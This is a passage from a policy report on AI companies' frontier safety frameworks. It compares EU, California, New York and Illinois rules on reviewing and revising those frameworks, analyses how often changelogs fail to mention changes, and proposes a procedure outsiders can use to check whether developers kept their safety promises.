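In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew a similar 2023 pledge to define the evaluations for each safety level before reaching the level below. By signing the code, it has in effect accepted a weaker version. The pledge had to be met during training, whereas the code requires the company to have the next tier defined by the time it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, which must happen before release at the latest. The code also requires only a high-level description of safeguards, though a company that left a row blank would not comply.

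OpenAI may already need to update its framework. Astra has reached the Critical threshold, which closely matches the third and highest cyber tier in the company's legal framework of May 2026. If OpenAI has put Astra on the European market and uses that document as its framework under the code, it needs to add a fourth cyber tier and an outline of safeguards for the third. OpenAI may have made both changes in an unpublished version that it sent to the AI Office.

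Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or forecasts they have made with other developers. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Larkfield, for example, might estimate a 20 percent chance of reaching the next cyber tier by the end of 2027 and a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028.

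These forecasts could help with the timing problem that has affected most of the promises in earlier sections. A regulator who knows that a company expects to reach a tier in nine months can ask whether its safeguards will be ready by then. But the estimates don't bind the company. The code's introductory clauses acknowledge that information about future developments may change, and reaching a tier a year earlier than forecast is not in itself a breach.

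### What the code adds to the AI Act

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The AI Act imposes the legal duties, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list and would have to demonstrate compliance in other ways.

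A developer can therefore depart from the code without automatically breaching the Act, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. A signatory that skipped its yearly assessment would lose the easiest way to show that it manages systemic risks properly, but it could still argue that it meets the Act's requirements by other means.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later, on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

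### California's yearly review

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "large frontier developers" to write, publish and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

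A large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. The law does not fix the date on which the year starts, which leaves three ways to work out when the first review is due:

- **By calendar year.** The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, so each company would owe a review by 31 December 2026.
- **From the law's start.** A year after the duty took effect is 1 January 2027, which makes almost no practical difference.
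- **From publication.** A company that first published its framework during 2026 could argue that its first review is due on the anniversary, some time in 2027.

For a company already covered in January, the end of 2026 is the safest date to treat as the deadline for its first review. It was therefore too soon in early December to say that any such company had missed it. A company that had already revised its framework during the year could reasonably count that revision as its review.

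A missed review might not lead to a fine, because the law does not list it among the violations that carry civil penalties. Those penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply to not publishing or sending a required document, making certain false or misleading statements, not reporting an incident, and not complying with the company's own framework.

The law can enforce reviews indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger updates. If Larkfield writes "we will review this framework every January" and then misses a review, it has failed to comply with its own framework and can be fined. The attorney general would have a harder case if Larkfield wrote only that it revisits the framework when circumstances require.

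The same rule could make other progression duties enforceable. If Larkfield put its promise to define Level 4 by 30 June 2027 into its California framework and then published nothing by that date, the attorney general could seek a penalty on 1 July. xAI's three-month deadline would have been much more serious under this rule. But the rule also gives a company's lawyers good reason to advise against firm dates or to put them in another document.

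Within 30 days of a "material modification" to its framework, the company must publish the new version and its justification for the change. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". If Larkfield drops one of its twenty tests, it might argue that the framework as a whole has not materially changed, so it does not have to publish a justification.

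The 30 days also allow a developer to use a new rule before publishing it. Larkfield could amend its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new version on 10 March and publish the amendment on 31 March. Its transparency report, due by the model's release, would have to summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework, so a careful reader might notice the difference from the published version. The attorney general might also argue that Larkfield had to follow the published version until it replaced it, but the law does not explicitly settle this.

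Since nobody outside the company receives the yearly review, employees are the most likely source of evidence that it did not take place. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report their company to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter.

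### New York and Illinois

New York has largely followed California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the governor first signed the act on 19 December 2025 and signed a substantial rewrite on 27 March 2026. One finding in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement about transparency and due care almost word for word.

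The rewrite also adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. It cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York can still punish repeated violations more heavily than California can.

New York's most useful addition may be administrative, since its act has separate sections on disclosure by large developers and on rulemaking. California's law lets officials make regulations only about equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. If New York's rulemaking power proves broader, officials could use it to clarify which changes count as material or what a proper review involves, without a new act.

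Illinois SB 315 adds outside audits, starting in 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Those audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final California law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

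An auditor could establish facts that are now hidden, such as whether a company carried out its review and when a trigger occurred. But the kind of audit California considered checks a company against its own framework, so a developer that weakened its framework in January and followed the weaker version all year would pass.

### A weaker framework, reviewed on time

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires that, before release, an outside team test any model that could help novices make biological weapons. Larkfield reviews the framework on schedule and replaces the outside team with its own staff. It publishes the new version within a week, with a changelog and an explanation that outside testing was slow.

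In California, the change passes each relevant clause:

1. **Yearly review.** Larkfield reviewed the framework on time. The words "as appropriate" leave the content of any update to the company and do not require it to be stricter.
2. **Publication.** The change is probably material, but Larkfield published it with a justification. The law sets no standard for how good the justification must be.
3. **Required topics.** The framework must describe how Larkfield approaches the use of third parties. It can explain that it no longer uses them for this test.
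4. **Compliance.** Larkfield has to follow the new version from now on, and can do so with its own staff. It would be in breach only if it had skipped the outside test while the old version applied.
5. **Honesty.** Larkfield could face a penalty if its explanation were materially false or misleading about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. An unconvincing reason isn't necessarily a false one.

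California's law helps the public see when a company weakens its safety framework, but doesn't prevent the company from doing so. The voluntary Seoul commitments also required companies to give public reasons for changing their approach, but set no penalty for failing to do so. The public may still miss some changes under California's law, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying every change, as Zhu found many had done.

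The same change would probably breach the EU code. Larkfield would satisfy the rules on timing and changelogs, and could satisfy the notification rule by sending the AI Office the new text. But independent outside evaluation is the norm under the code, and a company that skips it must show in its model report that it meets one of the permitted exceptions. The slowness of outside testing would be a weak argument for an exception.

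More broadly, the code requires every framework to be at least state-of-the-art. It defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice", meaning the methods that providers of such models accept as best. Larkfield therefore could not defend a weak framework just by showing that its competitors had weakened theirs too. It would have to improve its framework as the state of the art advanced, so the requirement is a progression duty as well as a limit on weakening.

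In a second hypothetical change, Larkfield raises its biological threshold so that only help to trained experts counts. The code requires it to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. A threshold that ignored novices would be hard to defend, because the code's description of weapons risks specifically includes making it much easier for malicious people to get started. California requires Larkfield to describe its thresholds but doesn't specify where to set them.

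Larkfield still has some room to weaken its framework in Europe. If it had been reassessing the framework every six months, it could switch to every twelve and still meet the legal minimum. Microsoft made a similar change in February 2026 and attributed it to its regulatory obligations. An unfortunate side effect of legal minimums is that a company doing more than the law requires can cut back to the required level and present the change as compliance.

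A company can also argue that it achieves equal safety by more efficient means, an approach the code's introductory clauses encourage. No clause lists what counts as state-of-the-art. The Commission would have to decide whether a framework fell short and then, since the code is voluntary, whether the company had breached the AI Act itself.

The result is probably the same in New York as in California, because New York's legislature closely followed the Californian model. Audits in Illinois could reveal the change, but they would stop it only if the auditors had a standard other than Larkfield's own text.

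### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and repeated its support for the law. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) noted. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and responses to safety incidents.

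Anthropic kept its RSP as a voluntary document. In version 3.4, it explained that it wanted the policy to focus on the risks it considers most important, and that it would handle any further legal requirements separately. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, which is far above California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

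This is a reasonable way to organise the work, but it affects which promises the law can enforce. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's legal framework, California can't fine the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP or the Roadmap. That reading is open to doubt, because the law's definition of a framework covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the RSP would seem to fit. Anthropic (2026) adds to the ambiguity by listing both documents under one heading on a web page about its voluntary commitments.

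In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog as well as the justification that SB 53 requires within 30 days of a material update. Zhu found an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. However, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the website that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the company's account of its changes against the texts.

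The withdrawal does not appear to break California's law, which requires a company to publish each modified framework but does not expressly require it to keep old versions online. But the withdrawal makes the changelog much less useful, because someone who suspected that Anthropic had left a weakened promise out of it would need a copy of the old framework saved before it was withdrawn.

Zhu also found that when Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it moved its promises about security audits to a compliance document, but its account of the revision did not connect their removal from the RSP with that document. The move may have strengthened the promises, since Anthropic can be penalized for breaking its legal framework but not for breaking a voluntary policy. But a reader of the RSP and its changelog would see only that the promises had been removed.

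OpenAI also keeps a separate legal document, its Frontier Governance Framework, whereas xAI adapted its existing framework. Because it has only one document, xAI would find it harder to argue that the law doesn't cover a promise it broke.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer over its safety framework or that California's attorney general had sued one under SB 53. The Commission had held its powers for only four months, California's first yearly reviews were barely due, and New York could not yet enforce its act. The Commission can also request information without announcing it, so it may have taken steps that are not public.

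California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. The European maximum for the larger company would be $1.5 billion. California's law does not specify how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether a company that ignored its framework for three months committed one violation or many.

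From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report on the whistleblower complaints the office has reviewed. These could include complaints that a developer missed a review or violated its framework, but the report must contain only anonymised, aggregated information, so it might not reveal which company a complaint concerns.

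## How outsiders can check whether a duty was kept

No one has publicly enforced these legal duties so far, so researchers, journalists and watchdog groups still do most of the checking. They can compare successive versions of a framework, score it against a checklist, read what the company admits about itself, or rely on reviewers the company lets in. Comparing versions works well for published promises, but to check events inside a company, such as a test result or the start of a training run, outsiders need the company's account or a reviewer's.

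### Comparing versions

In May 2025, Obsolete compared versions of Anthropic's policy and reported that it no longer contained the ASL-4 pledge. Zhu has since compared versions systematically for the seven developers that have issued more than one. Companies don't always keep old versions online, so 14 of the 50 files Zhu collected came from the Internet Archive. Zhu could not retrieve three other known versions.

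Zhu's study traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. It counts any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or as a recommendation. Zhu then looked for new commitments.

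The main measure is the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the company's own account of a revision does not identify. Each change goes into one of three groups:

- **Announced.** Someone who read only the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partly announced.** The account names the commitment, or a specific group of commitments, but not how it changed. Microsoft's changelog, for example, mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the interval doubled from six months to twelve.
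- **Silent.** The account does not identify the change at all.

If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partly announced and S are silent, there are two versions of the rate:

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Outsiders can compare a framework's revisions with the developer's own changelog, as Zhu did for OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI's twelve-item changelog announced 18, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The changelog therefore left out 24 percent of the changes (the lenient rate), or 57 percent if partly announced changes are also counted (the strict rate). One of the ten omitted changes concerned outside access. In 2023 OpenAI promised to continue enabling external research and government access for model releases, but the 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party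 evaluation.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
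| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Across the eight revisions that had an account of their changes, the strict rate, which counts material changes that were unannounced or only partly announced, was 64 percent (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced ones, was 30 percent (118 of 392). The strict rate matters to someone who reads only the changelog. A watchdog with time to compare the texts may care more about the lenient rate, since even a vague mention shows where to look.

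Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in about 14,300 words, yet 58 of its 86 changes were silent or only partly announced. Zhu found lower strict rates where companies listed more separate items, and contrasted Microsoft's six items for 21 changes with OpenAI's twelve for 42. But both companies published one item for every 3.5 changes, so the contrast doesn't show that a more detailed list helps. A marked-up copy of the text, or redline, is more reliable, though readers still have to work out which edits matter. In the one redlined revision Zhu traced, Anthropic's version 3.1, all five material changes were marked in the redline, but Anthropic announced only three of them in its prose accounts.

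### The direction of the changes

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated them. The 230 include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, which Zhu counted as weakened. Excluding those 54 from both totals lowers the share to 70 percent.

It also leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings, removals and relocations make up about 48 percent of all material changes. The omission matters for progression duties because a company that fulfils one will often add something, such as a new threshold. But not every addition is an improvement, since a new sentence saying that the company "may" do something also counts as an addition.

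By the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. By the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies therefore left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to describe them vaguely. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for faster AI progress, it announced only that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, because the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in the new parts.

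### How far to trust the figures

The study's biggest weakness is that no human coded the data independently of Zhu. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had also written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. All the later checks used Claude models too. Anthropic makes Claude, and the study covers Anthropic's framework, so a check by another person, or at least by another company's model, would have been valuable.

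The models agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether the company had announced it. When two additional Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, agreement on the second question was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent in Zhu's coding. The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, mostly because Zhu reclassified changes from silent to partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Without a comparison with other industries, nobody can say whether 64 percent is unusually high.

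Zhu's data do not separate progression duties from other duties. The nine categories cover six aspects of evaluations (scope, triggers, methods, outside involvement, disclosure and consequences), plus governance, security and mitigation. A promise to write a definition later could fall into several of them. The twelve pairs also leave out two of the most relevant revisions, in which Anthropic withdrew its ASL-4 pledge and Google DeepMind filled several of the gaps it had listed in 2024.

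This way of coding could even count a kept promise as a weakening. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, promises to define Level 4, publishes the definition and then deletes the promise. A coder might record one addition and one removal, and only the removal would count towards the 75 percent. Zhu has published the coding sheet with the wording of each commitment, so another researcher could mark the progression duties and calculate separate figures for them.

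### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric turns broad promises into a list of questions with the same scoring rules for every company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to assess eight commitments that 15 companies made to the US government in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence it had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

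The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but 17 percent fits the company scores it reports.

A company scored zero when the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even if it had acted on the commitment. It might have excellent security and say little about it, partly to avoid helping attackers. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models that generate either and so met the commitment automatically.

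*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assesses companies' promises rather than their conduct. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from AI and other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means that much of the shortfall isn't due to immature science.

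Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. Such promises, many of which are progression duties, leave outsiders little to assess before a risk appears. A rubric can deduct points for the missing detail, but a single score can't show whether the company later supplied it.

If Larkfield scores 40 percent in December 2027, it may have risen from 25 percent or fallen from 55. Even two scores on the same rubric might not show whether it kept a particular promise. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, fully meeting one more would add about 1.5 points. Larkfield could define Level 4 on time, drop its outside tests in the same revision and end up with the same total. To use a rubric as evidence on a progression duty, an outsider would need the scores for the item covering that duty before and after the deadline, and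 would need to know which version of the framework each score was based on. Anthropic's 34 percent, for example, was for a policy that the company completely rewrote two months later.

The White House study has no score from before the companies signed, so it can't show how much their conduct changed as a result. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one.

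### What companies admit

Anthropic disclosed in its October 2024 review that it had finished evaluations three days late. Outsiders would probably never have learned this otherwise, because they could read the three-month rule in the company's policy but could not see when the tests ended.

The evaluations were three days late, and Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams improve how they drew out the model's abilities. It resolved the problem by clarifying how to measure the interval and extending it to six months. If the six-month interval had already applied, the evaluations would have been nearly three months early.

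Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change. It said the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and it kept a separate trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute. But the new rule allowed a model to improve through fine-tuning for twice as long before a full assessment, and Anthropic set this longer deadline itself after missing the old one. The lapse should still be labelled "kept late", since Anthropic changed the rule only afterwards.

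In a less clear-cut case from the same review, Anthropic had used a test it considered better in place of the sample autonomy tasks in its policy, without updating the policy. It said the policy's ambiguous wording could be read as requiring an update, and it counted this among the instances where it had fallen short. A company that wanted a cleaner record could have chosen the other reading and reported nothing.

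Admissions like these are good evidence that a lapse occurred, because a company has little reason to invent one, but they are poor evidence that there were no others. Anthropic chose what to examine and judged for itself that the lapses posed minimal risk. The later entries on the same web page, which run to May 2026, contain no similar list. Ranking companies by how many lapses they admit would also be unfair, because a company that never reviews itself would have none to report.

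Self-reports can also omit important details. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the RSP since the previous report, but its cover gives only the month, August 2026. If it is the second regular report, which was due by 24 August, readers can't tell from the cover whether it was on time or up to a week late.

### Letting reviewers in

Anthropic has promised a roughly annual third-party review covering the main procedures in version 3.4 of its RSP. The reviewer could check, for instance, whether Risk Reports came out on schedule and whether the right people approved them. The review would not assess the quality of the safety arguments in those reports, because Anthropic limited it to procedure.

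No result of such a review appears to be public. Anthropic promised to commission one but did not promise to publish it, and did not say when the year starts. The promise should therefore be labelled "cannot be judged from public evidence". A one-page statement naming the reviewer, the period covered and any breaches would be enough to change that label.

Outsiders would learn more from external reviews of the Risk Reports themselves. Under the full procedure in version 3.4, reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. They assess the company's reasoning, state where they disagree and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy requires this procedure only in limited circumstances, but Anthropic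 has gone further. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, states that METR had carried out several reviews of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year.

Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions but may not reveal what they cover.

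Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, so it investigates narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This seriously limits anyone checking a promise, because readers can't tell whether a reviewer found no problems or could not get permission to report them. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

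METR's team might be able to fill some gaps in the public evidence, such as when a model first reached a warning mark, whether a confidential analysis exists, or when Anthropic stopped a routine check. However, Anthropic described the team's task as assessing risk, and no public document lists checking the company's old promises one by one as part of that task. OpenAI's embedded assessors have a similar gap in their assignments.

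Reviewers also depend on the company's consent. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Both companies choose their own reviewers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company that can refuse one reviewer and invite another has some influence over what the public learns, even if every reviewer is honest.

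The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful for checking progression duties, since employees may remember when a team started or abandoned work even if no document records it.

### A procedure for checking a promise

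1. **Archive the text.** Save the framework on the day it appears, with any changelog and announcement, and put a copy in a public archive. Check the file again later, because companies sometimes replace a document without changing its version number.
2. **Fix the trigger.** Write down the date or event that makes the duty due, and what would show that it has occurred. If only the company can see the event, note that now.
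3. **List the deliverables.** Give each its own line, with the exact verb. A promise to define a capability, test for it and build safeguards against it has three deliverables, and the company may deliver only one.
4. **Record changes made before the due date.** Compare each new version with the archived text and note when any change took effect. A change made after the trigger doesn't alter what was already owed.
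5. **Assign a label to each deliverable.** Use "cannot be judged from public evidence" if a necessary fact is missing, and name the fact. Where the text changed, state which version the label applies to, as with Anthropic's ASL-4 pledge.

Anthropic's late evaluations are a simple test of the procedure. The archived text is the 2023 policy, the trigger is the end of the three-month interval, and the deliverable is a completed round of tests. Anthropic extended the interval to six months after the deadline had passed, so the label is "kept late". If Anthropic had not admitted the delay, the second step would have failed and the label would have been "cannot be judged".

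The procedure would work for more promises if developers published a few additional records. Anthropic already keeps partial versions of most of them.

| Step | Record the developer would publish | Partial example |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the text | Every version, with its date, at a permanent address | Anthropic's list of RSP versions |
| Fix the trigger | The dates when each round of tests began, ended and first reached a warning mark | Anthropic's admission about the three-day delay |
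| List the deliverables | Each finished text, or a dated statement from a reviewer who has seen it | SecureBio's pilot review of a Risk Report |
| Record changes | A redline and a list of every changed commitment, with its direction | Redlines for five of Anthropic's eight RSP revisions |
| Assign a label | A register of open duties with their original wording, due date and outcome | Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals |

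Zhu's main recommendation to lawmakers is to require a list of changes with an entry for each altered commitment, because current rules in California and the EU require reasons or a changelog but not this list. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a good model for the register of commitments because it keeps each closed goal's original wording next to its target date and status. Anthropic could extend this to the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy with little work.

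Some records have to stay confidential, such as security plans or tests that a model could learn to pass. A company could still show that such a record existed on a given date by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. The code doesn't reveal the contents, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. If OpenAI had written a Critical standard by 7 August 2026 and published its hash that day, an assessor could later have checked the document against the code and confirmed that it existed before Astra's release. The assessor would still have to read the document to judge whether it was strict enough, and look at OpenAI's training records to see whether anyone had followed it.
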